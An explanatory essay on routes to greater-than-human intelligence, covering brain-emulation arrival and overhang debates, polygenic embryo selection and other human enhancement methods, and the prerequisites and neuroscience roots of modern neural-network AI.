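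Shulman and Sandberg (2010) described a similar pattern for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which examines the argument that cheap computing power equal to the brain's would lead to human-level AI software within about two decades. If hardware is the obstacle, the first system will run on one of the largest computers available, and the supply of hardware will initially limit growth. If software is the obstacle, the first system will arrive later, with a large hardware overhang, and the change will be abrupt. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), adds that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. He hoped that an early, hardware-limited emulation might avoid an abrupt change, but conceded that emulation would have the same overhang if researchers got stuck on the neuroscience.

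Emulation that arrives late might still arrive more smoothly than this if functional models improved gradually. An emulation with poor learning rules might stay coherent for an hour, a later version for a week and a better one for a year. Each version would publicly demonstrate progress unless its builders hid it, and the early ones would have limited economic value. A sudden arrival would require a single discovery to turn a useless model into a reliable one.

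Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. These two recommendations can conflict. Scanning people in 2035 and learning how to run the scans in 2060 would make the first emulations more varied, but they would also start with 25 years of accumulated hardware.

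### Would the first group keep its lead?

In November 2008, Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, debated this in a series of blog posts. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, but he doubted that this group would be much more than a year ahead of the others, because there were few ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment.

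In Hanson's scenario, the first emulation costs too much to be useful, so the groups compete to make emulation cheaper. He expected easy savings of several orders of magnitude, then thousands of small improvements, many of which would leak to competitors. The first group to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one.

Shulman concentrated on the moment when running an emulation becomes cheaper than hiring one of the engineers who build it. The project can then copy its best engineers instead of recruiting new ones. Let $s$ be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, $h$ the project's hardware, and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

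$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Research increases $s$, which increases $e$, which allows more research on the same hardware. The outcome depends on how quickly $e$ rises with $s$. If $e$ is proportional to $s$, so that $e = ks$, then $s$ doubles every $\ln 2/(hk)$ years, and a hundred times the hardware makes it double a hundred times as fast. If the returns to research diminish quickly, growth slows instead. Shulman thought fast growth was likely because thousands of human engineers would still be making good progress when the project replaced them with a much larger emulated workforce.

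Hanson and Shulman both expected emulations to become cheap, multiply and change the economy. They disagreed about whether having the cheapest emulated researchers would help a group stay ahead. Hanson said it wouldn't, because a group that used its own emulations for research would give up the rent they could earn elsewhere. Owning emulations would make the group rich, but other rich groups could pay for research too. Shulman replied that if the leader kept its design secret, nobody else could hire emulated engineers, so each dollar the leader spent on research would buy far more than a rival's dollar.

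Hanson's argument works once emulations are for sale. Shulman is right that, before then, the leader can buy something its rivals can't. The dispute therefore depends on how long the leader can keep its design secret and do without the revenue from selling it. Hanson thought leaks and the prospect of profit would end this period early. Shulman thought a few months of secrecy might be enough, and that a government would probably take over the project.

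They also disagreed about whether copies of one person would cooperate. Shulman imagined an employer that would carefully choose the people to copy, test the copies' loyalty, and regularly restore their minds from saved versions. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

The dispute also depends on the size of the overhang. Suppose the leader has a year's head start and can use 1% of the world's 40 million chips. At 20,000 chips per emulation, it can run 20 emulated researchers, which would add little to a project that already employs thousands of people. At 200 chips per emulation, it can run 2,000, which might double the workforce. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of emulated work costs $40,000 in the first case and $400 in the second. Only the second is anywhere near an engineer's pay, which is the condition Shulman set. Hanson's scenario is therefore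 the better guide if computing power comes last, and Shulman's becomes plausible if the functional model comes last and hardware is already cheap and plentiful.

### Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Sandberg's 2014 model estimates how likely the requirements for brain emulation are to be met in different orders. It assumes emulation needs four things: enough computing power to simulate a brain in sufficient detail, a project with the budget to buy that power, a way to scan at least one human brain in that detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Nobody knows when these conditions will be met, so the model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times.

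The level of detail varies around a fairly detailed electrical model of neurons and determines how much computing power an emulation needs. The computing budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Future computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to random samples of historical data, so it eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning begins sometime in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. The neuroscience starts at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg found it the hardest part to estimate. In each run, emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

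The model gives a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, if it ever arrives, and only 2.4% before 2040. Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data and a plain exponential curve:

| Computing forecast | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | What arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2053–2080 | 2064 | hardware 56%, scanning 8%, neuroscience 35% |
| Older data | 2047–2074 | 2059 | hardware 32%, scanning 17%, neuroscience 51% |
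| Exponential curve | 2101–2129 | 2115 | usually hardware |

These dates exclude the runs in which computers never become powerful enough. Those runs make up 20% of the main version and 51% of the version with older data. Using a different curve for computing power moves the median by half a century, so the date deserves little trust. Sandberg describes the results as largely a combination of his own guesses.

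The model measures overhang by the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first one arrives. Sandberg chose $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. When hardware comes last, the model's setup limits the number to between 0.001 and 1. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number is usually below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in a sizeable minority of runs. In the most extreme runs, the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

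Data from 2025 would change several of Sandberg's inputs. The estimate of $10^{19}$ operations per second for a fairly detailed human model is in the lower half of the 2008 roadmap's range, which makes hardware less likely to come last. His $1 billion budget limit also looks too low, since xAI had already built a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 per chip. The 20,000 chips for one emulation would cost $600 million at that price, and only about 7% of his random budgets are that large. AI companies have paid for computers of this size, but that doesn't show that anyone would pay to run an emulation on them.

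The model needs a separate budget for scanning, which it currently lacks. A first human connectome would cost around $100 billion, so lack of money could delay the scan long after the method worked. The 2025 data do little to narrow the wide range for neuroscience, since no one has yet faithfully emulated even the worm. Together, these changes would reduce hardware's 56% share and move most of it to neuroscience, with some going to scanning.

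### Which part looks likely to be last?

Functional models, especially the rules of learning, will probably be the last part anyone works out. Computers of roughly the right size exist, and researchers know how to make scanning cheaper and faster. But they don't yet know which processes matter for learning or how to observe them in a whole brain.

The scan may still be finished last. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calls scanning and working out the rules "largely independent" challenges. They need different skills, but the choice of stains depends on the rules, so a sensible project would work out the rules first. Schons's schedule, which starts with small animals, follows the same logic. The rules might then be discovered suddenly, but years of conspicuous scanning would follow, giving governments and rivals time to react while the overhang kept growing.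 This delay would disappear if somebody had already scanned human brains in enough detail.

We can be fairly confident that computing power won't be last for the levels of detail that the 2025 report analysed, but that conclusion would fail if accurate models needed much more detail. Whether functional models or scanning will be last is much less certain, because it depends on whether anyone will spend tens of billions of dollars on a human scan once the models work.

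## What must exist before people can be made much more intelligent?

Human enhancement starts from a brain that already works, so it needs neither a brain scan nor a functional model. Its other requirements vary greatly by method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) reviews most of the candidates, looking for one that could produce many people seven standard deviations above the average. With the average IQ set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, this would mean an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He says he made up the numbers in his summary table, and his other estimates are rough, but the overview is a useful guide to what each method still lacks.

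### Embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation. Selecting embryos this way requires IVF, cheap DNA reading and a score that predicts intelligence, all of which exist.

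The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times \sigma \times r$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the embryos' genetic potential for IQ, and $r$ is the accuracy of the score, meaning its correlation with those genetic differences. The remaining factor, $e_n$, is the expected value of the best of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draw falls below $x$, the chance that all $n$ do is $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best draw, and averaging $x$ over that density gives

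$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The top-scoring embryo is on average $e_n$ standard deviations above its siblings in score. With an imperfect score, only a fraction $r$ of that lead carries over to its genetic potential.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a spread of 7.5 points. One can get this figure by assuming that genes explain half of the variance in IQ and that half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings, since $15 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 7.5$. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, calls the figure conservative and gives a range of 7 to 11 points. With 7.5, the formula yields these gains in IQ points:

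| Embryos | $e_n$ | Perfect score | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 9.7 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. The chance that a new embryo is the best so far falls from 1 in 11 for the eleventh to 1 in 101 for the 101st, and even if it is the best, it is probably only slightly better than the previous one. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 10.5 IQ points from 100 embryos and 11.5 from 200. Since $e_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, even a million embryos and a perfect polygenic score would add less than 40 points.

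### How accurate are current scores?

Polygenic scores can explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes, according to *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026). Choosing among siblings is harder. Some variants are more common in wealthy families, for example, so a score can predict test results partly by predicting wealth. That doesn't help tell siblings apart, because they grow up in the same family.

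*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. A sibling whose genetic score was one standard deviation higher did, on average, 0.355 standard deviations better on a short reasoning test. The figure for the population as a whole was 0.406, so most of the association remained within families. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. Correcting for this noise raised the sibling figure to 0.456 for underlying ability.

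Siblings' scores vary about $1/\sqrt{2}$ times as much as those of unrelated people, so the best of ten embryos would gain

$$1.54 \times 15 \times \frac{0.456}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 7.4 \text{ IQ points},$$

or 5.8 points without the correction. In the terms of the table, the accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.65. Correcting for noise is reasonable, because parents want an able child rather than a child who does well on a particular morning, but the result depends on how noisy the test really is. The score also belongs to a company that has not published the formula, so outsiders can't check its accuracy for themselves.

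*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that embryo selection is of limited use for traits that vary continuously, such as intelligence, though it could considerably reduce the risk of some diseases. That is a fair warning to a single couple, who could never tell whether selection had made their child more intelligent, because so much else affects intelligence. Across thousands of children, though, these other influences would largely cancel out, so even a small average gain would be detectable.

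In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics advertised a new embryo score worth 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who ignored the score would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from using it is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 estimate in the journal *Cell* was about 3 points with ten and 2.5 with five. If the company's figures are right, scores have become roughly twice as good in seven years. Its figures agree well with the sibling study, but both used the same reasoning test in UK Biobank, so a flaw in that test would affect both.

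Gains in actual clinics would be smaller than the formula predicts. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the typical number of embryos at about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the scores available in 2016, he calculated that simply choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 points. When he modelled the losses in two groups of real IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Better scores would increase these gains but wouldn't prevent embryos from failing to implant.

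Several companies nevertheless sell the service. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the typical price of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000 and reports an estimate that hundreds of children had been born after such screening by 2025. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. A week before the Nucleus launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog and the 7-point estimate could both be right, because a score can raise the average outcome without reliably identifying the smartest embryo.

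### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. They expected much larger changes if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would allow selection over many generations in the laboratory. Researchers call this iterated embryo selection, and Sparrow (2013) called it "in vitro eugenics".

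In this procedure, technicians choose the embryos with the best scores, turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that turning the stem cells into eggs and sperm would take six months or less. Embryos have no eggs or sperm, so without a way to make them from stem cells, each generation would have to grow up before it could produce the next, and each round would take decades.

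Repeating selection over several generations avoids the diminishing returns in the table. Selecting from more of one couple's embryos is limited to the genetic combinations those two people can produce. A new generation combines the best embryos from different couples, so its average starts at the level of the embryos selected in the previous round. If each round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50 and take about five years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection uses up variation and the score becomes less reliable for genomes unlike those of the people used to develop it.

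Laboratory-made eggs would make repeated selection possible and would also provide hundreds of embryos for a single round. With 500 embryos and today's best score, the formula gives a gain of about 15 points, twice the gain from ten embryos.

Benson-Tilsen thinks existing genetic scores for IQ are good enough for very large changes. A score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations would then raise expected IQ by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. This assumes the relationship holds far outside the range in which anyone has measured it. He also proposes methods other than repeated embryo selection, such as choosing individual chromosomes or repeating only the cell division that reshuffles the chromosomes.

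The main bottleneck, in his view, is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry marks that an embryo needs for healthy development, but a cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks even if its genes are right. Biologists don't fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them, and there is no price trend to help predict when they will. In his survey of the methods, Branwen estimated that repeated selection was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. In 2026 the start-up Conception was trying to turn human blood cells into eggs, which would supply one part of the procedure, but City News Service still describes that work as being at the frontier of biotechnology.

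Even after an embryo method is ready, the children it produces must grow up before they can do research. A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would turn 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. An exceptionally gifted person could do useful research sooner, perhaps at 20. If laboratory eggs and sperm became safe in 2036 and the breeding took five years, the first researchers produced this way would start work in the early 2060s. More funding can speed up the biology but can do little to shorten childhood. The first child screened polygenically as an embryo was born in 2020 and will not turn 20 until 2040.

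### Editing embryos and adult brains

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors already have, whereas gene editing can add others. Tools such as CRISPR find a chosen stretch of DNA and change it. To raise intelligence substantially, scientists would need to know which variants cause higher intelligence, make a great many changes in one cell, and avoid damaging the rest of the genome.

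The first requirement is stricter for editing than for selection. Neighbouring pieces of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant that has no effect itself can predict intelligence just because it lies near a useful one. Such a marker works for choosing an embryo, because an embryo with the marker usually has the useful variant too, but changing only the marker would not affect intelligence. A large genetic study can therefore produce a good score for selection and still be a poor guide to editing.

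The gain per edit is also small. At an illustrative 0.2 IQ points per correct edit, fifty edits would add 10 points if they all worked, but only 5 if half of the targets were just markers for the variants that affect intelligence. Branwen judged that the methods of 2016 and 2017 could make only a few different edits. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, but he had targeted a single gene, aiming for resistance to HIV. An edited child would take as long to grow up as a selected one.

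Writing the whole genome from scratch would avoid the limit on edits and could include any variant, but Branwen estimated a cost of $30 million to $1 billion and a wait of more than 15 years for a complete genome. The new DNA would still need the right epigenetic marks.

Editing adults' brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and the patient could consent. Besides knowing the causal variants, doctors would need a way to deliver the editor to a large share of the brain's cells. No such treatment exists, but Benson-Tilsen's optimistic guess is that it could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. He expects the same edits to do much less in an adult than in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes act during development, adults are past some periods of easy learning, and many cells would not receive the edits.

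### Drugs and nutrition

Drugs act fastest and have the smallest known effects on healthy people. *SRG 4*, a later post in the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought cognitive-enhancement drugs were probably not very promising. Branwen told the post's author that he would not be surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, gave ordinary people 3 IQ points. Even a 3-point gain would be less than half of what selection among ten embryos might achieve.

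Better nutrition and less lead in the environment can also raise a population's intelligence without new technology. They remove something that holds people back, so they help most where conditions are worst. Benson-Tilsen calls eliminating lead poisoning an absolute priority but doesn't expect it to make the cleverest people much more intelligent.

He also describes a more ambitious approach. Certain signalling molecules, such as hormones, switch on whole networks of genes. If a few such molecules control how easily children learn, doctors might be able to use them to restore that ability in adults. They would first have to find the molecules and show that the treatment was safe. It might still fail, because the brain prunes many long-distance connections during childhood and a drug may be unable to regrow them.

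### Brain-computer interfaces

Surgeons already implant electrodes to relieve Parkinson's disease, and experimental implants let paralysed people write or control a robot arm. These devices restore abilities that patients have lost. Making a healthy person much more intelligent is a different problem. An implanted calculator would only save its owner from taking out a phone, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that a computer could make someone much more intelligent with present knowledge, because nobody knows what it should calculate.

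*SRG 4* summarises several of Bostrom's reasons for doubting brain implants. Surgery carries serious health risks, and an implant has to compete with eyes, ears and hands, which already work well. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, but people still read slowly because understanding takes time, so a faster input might just leave more information waiting to be understood. He also thinks one brain could not simply download knowledge from another, because every brain represents concepts in its own way.

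A more plausible use of implants would be to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen infers that communication between distant regions matters a lot for intelligence and that wires might add to it. The neurons would learn to use the new connections, so engineers would not have to program them. Implants could link several areas of one brain, two people's brains, or a brain and neurons grown in a dish.

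He estimates that a large effect within one brain would need over a million connections, and that implants provide fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. A million dead neurons would all be at the sites the implant was supposed to improve, even though they would be a tiny share of the brain's 86 billion. Links between two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, which makes them easier to try. It is unclear, though, whether two linked people would solve problems much better than two people talking.

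Surgeons might also transplant neurons. This would require growing more than 100 million good neurons outside the body, placing them safely and getting them to join the existing circuits. Like implants, transplants would not require the patient to repeat the brain development of childhood, although learning to use the new tissue could take years.

### Why has evolution not done this already?

Some people doubt that any simple treatment can make healthy people much more intelligent. If one mutation could raise intelligence without drawbacks, and intelligence helped our ancestors to survive and have children, the mutation should have spread to everyone long ago. So if nobody has an easy improvement, it probably either has a hidden drawback or could not have been produced by natural selection. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law, after a mouse whose extraordinary intelligence does not last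 in a story by Daniel Keyes.

The argument rules out less than it seems to. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg divided the exceptions to it into changed trade-offs, limits on what evolution could produce, and differences between reproductive success and what people value.

Trade-offs have changed because people now live in a different environment. A brain that burned more energy could have made a person starve in a famine, but a well-fed person could fuel it with one more sandwich a day. A larger head made birth more dangerous before caesarean sections. These changes weaken the old reasons against a brain that is larger or uses more energy, but they don't show that such a brain would be more intelligent.

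Natural selection also could not have produced some designs, such as metal wires or radio links in the brain, because it works through small changes to living things. It removes slightly harmful mutations slowly, and new ones keep appearing, so everyone carries many. This is why Bostrom is interested in genetic "spell-checking", the removal of such mutations. Embryo selection benefits too, because thousands of variants each have an effect too small for natural selection to spread or remove them quickly. A polygenic score combines these effects, so embryos can be selected on all the variants at once.

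Finally, a trait can benefit people while reducing how many children they have. If very intelligent people tended to have fewer children, natural selection would work against the genes that contribute to high intelligence, even though parents might want those genes for their child.

Algernon's law therefore counts most heavily against drugs, since a pill that adjusts the level of one chemical often does what a mutation could have done. It counts least against selection for intelligence within the range already found in living people. Some people are already much more intelligent than others without being obviously ill, so the necessary combinations of genes can't all cause serious harm.

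### Side effects, ancestry and consent

Choosing an embryo for one trait also changes any other trait that the same genes affect. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* looked for such side effects in 20 psychological traits of American children and found mostly good ones, including fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and no significant increase in autistic symptoms. A comparison within families covered 19 diseases and showed a clear effect only for high blood pressure, which was less common among people with higher scores. These results are reassuring about a gain of a few points but are weak evidence about a gain of 50, which would require genomes unlike any in the data. Parents could also use scores for several traits at once, as Branwen recommends, so that an embryo with a high risk of illness would no longer rank first.

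There is no long-term evidence from children yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined scores for breast cancer, concludes that researchers have not fully tested such scores in embryos or established their effects on children's later health.

The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. Among American children, the 2026 score kept 66% of its predictive strength in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans. If it lost as much strength when comparing siblings, the 7.4-point gain from ten embryos would shrink to about 4.9 and 4.4 points, respectively. Larger and more varied genetic databases would help. At current prices, the families who gain most will be rich and, until such databases exist, of European ancestry.

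Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a baby can't consent to having its genome chosen, but replies that the same methods could make it exceptionally healthy. No child consents to its genes anyway. This reply is strong for ordinary embryo selection, since the child usually wouldn't have been born otherwise. It is less convincing for editing, where a mistake harms someone who could have lived without it. Repeated selection would also require many donors to avoid inbreeding, so children would be less closely related to their parents.

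### Would enhanced people be superhuman?

Ordinary embryo selection would mainly produce more people at the top of the human range. If everybody used it and the average IQ rose by 7.5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would increase from 0.13% to 0.62%. But Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF, and at that level the number above 145 would rise by about a third. Those additional people would probably produce more science, but none of them would be outside the range we already know. Cloning has the same limit, because a copy of a genius can't be expected to surpass the original.

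Repeated selection might go further. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom as saying that genetic methods could produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. If the bell curve held at such extremes, there would be only about a one-in-seven chance that any of the roughly 117 billion people who have ever lived reached Benson-Tilsen's seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. But IQ tests rank people against other people, so nobody knows what a score that high would mean in practice.

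Such a person also would not clearly meet the definition of superhuman intelligence, which requires greatly exceeding the best humans in virtually all domains. A commenter on *SRG 4* points out that even somebody far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could not be an expert in every field, because learning takes time and memory is limited. The enhanced person might outdo the best chemist after ten years of studying chemistry but know little law. A large group of such people could cover every field between them.

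Another way past the human range is to engineer a bigger brain and a larger skull to hold it, as *Biological superintelligence* suggests. This would need more than a list of the genetic variants that distinguish clever people from average ones, since no living person has such a brain to copy. The additional neurons would also need long connections, and Benson-Tilsen suspects that these connections, rather than the number of neurons, may limit human problem-solving.

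## What did AI need first, and was an understanding of the brain part of it?

Most of today's AI runs on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It neither copies a brain, as emulation does, nor improves one, as enhancement does. To make a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, engineers feed text to a network and have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the engineers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing software and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model's skills develop through this training procedure rather than being written by the engineers.

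This approach uses computing power, data, a training method that works on very large networks, and a great deal of money.

### Which of these were prerequisites?

Researchers had the central training method long before they could use it on a large scale. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, became widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun was using it to train a network to read handwritten digits. Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their network resembled LeCun's but was larger and had some useful refinements. They also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two video-game graphics chips that could train the network in about six days.

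Computing power is therefore a prerequisite for this kind of AI, although nobody can name a fixed amount, because better methods achieve the same result with less. It also takes far more computing to train a model than to run it. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations for a network with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

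$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

Running Chinchilla takes about $2N$ operations per token, or $7 \times 10^{12}$ per second at 50 tokens a second. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the human brain's computing power at $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. A computer at the bottom of that range could run 14 copies of Chinchilla at once, but would need nearly 190 years to train it. Chinchilla was far below human level, but the example shows why hardware as fast as a brain was not enough to develop such models.

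Data is a prerequisite too, because a learning system needs something to learn from. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's prediction error $L$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A bigger network doesn't reduce the error caused by limited data, so extra computing power can't fully make up for a shortage of text. But the data doesn't have to come from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because a program can check who won. Human writing may be replaceable in the same way for mathematics and programming, but nobody has built a generally capable system without it.

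AI needs some training method, but it may not have to be backpropagation. When he wrote the paper in 1997, Bostrom thought backpropagation worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He also noted that it needs a correct answer for every output, which seemed hard to supply outside specialised tasks. Faster chips and many small improvements dealt with the size limit. Language models avoid the need for a separate supply of correct answers because the text they train on already contains the next word.

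Money mostly determines when the other ingredients arrive. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on why AI stagnated for decades. Researchers had $10 million computers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper about as fast as budgets shrank, so their machines stayed at around a million instructions per second. A larger budget in 1975 would have bought more computing power sooner, though no budget could have bought a 2012 chip. Today, revenue from AI helps pay for its hardware. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026.

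### The expectation that brain science would supply the software

Bostrom expected hardware to match the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 on his lower estimate of that power, and between 2015 and 2024 on his upper one. Both forecasts held up. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second by October 2005, and supercomputers passed $10^{17}$ in the following decade.

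Bostrom thought the software could come from neuroscience. The software would need the brain's learning rules, of which there might be only two or three, a suitable initial network structure, and rich sensory input. Cameras and microphones could already provide the input. He cited evidence that the cortex is flexible, which matters because the initial structure would be a serious obstacle if every mental ability depended on its own inborn circuit. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough of the basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012.

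The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected brain scanning to improve exponentially, as computers had, which would let researchers reverse-engineer one brain region after another. He predicted that they would have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Neural networks did take off in 2012, but with a training method from the 1980s that Bostrom had described as biologically unrealistic. Neuroscientists still don't know the brain's learning rules and have not reverse-engineered the cortex. Bostrom and Kurzweil therefore predicted the dates much better than they predicted where the software would come from. Bostrom also deserves credit for arguing that a fairly uniform network could acquire most of its abilities from experience, without a separate design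 for each one. A language model does roughly this with text.

### What neuroscience contributed

The artificial neuron is neuroscience's clearest contribution. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when its inputs reach a threshold. Modern networks use a descendant of it:

$$y = \varphi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

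The unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a simple curve $\varphi$. It has none of a real neuron's spikes, chemistry or branches. Statisticians were using similar weighted sums, so someone might have arrived at neural networks without thinking about neurons. But the brain gave researchers a reason to connect many such units and to keep working on them through decades of poor results.

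Convolutional networks, the type LeCun and Krizhevsky used, were also partly inspired by biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges at particular places and angles, and others that still responded when the edge shifted slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modeled on these cells in 1980, and LeCun trained a similar design with backpropagation. The main idea is to look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. An engineer could have reached it by noticing that moving an object within an image doesn't change what the object is, so the biology helped but was not a prerequisite.

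Reinforcement learning came from studies of animal behaviour, which need no knowledge of what happens inside the animal. In one common version, a program estimates the value $V$ of each situation and corrects its estimate by the prediction error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s$ the old situation, $s'$ the new one, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like $\delta$. They fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, and fall below their normal rate when expected juice fails to arrive. In this case the equation came first, and neuroscientists used it to explain the brain.

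The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, owes much less to neuroscience. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into percentages, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values:

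$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. Researchers call this "attention", a word from psychology, but they did not copy it from a brain circuit. Graphics chips could process all the words of a training text at once, which was a major advantage. Older recurrent networks processed one word at a time while updating an internal state, which is more like what a brain does, and they were slower to train.

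Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. The evidence for it came from experiments on neural networks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along smooth curves as size, data and computing power grew. Knowledge of the brain did offer some encouragement. Moravec had used the retina to estimate how much computing a brain does, and he and Bostrom used such estimates to blame AI's early failures on weak hardware.

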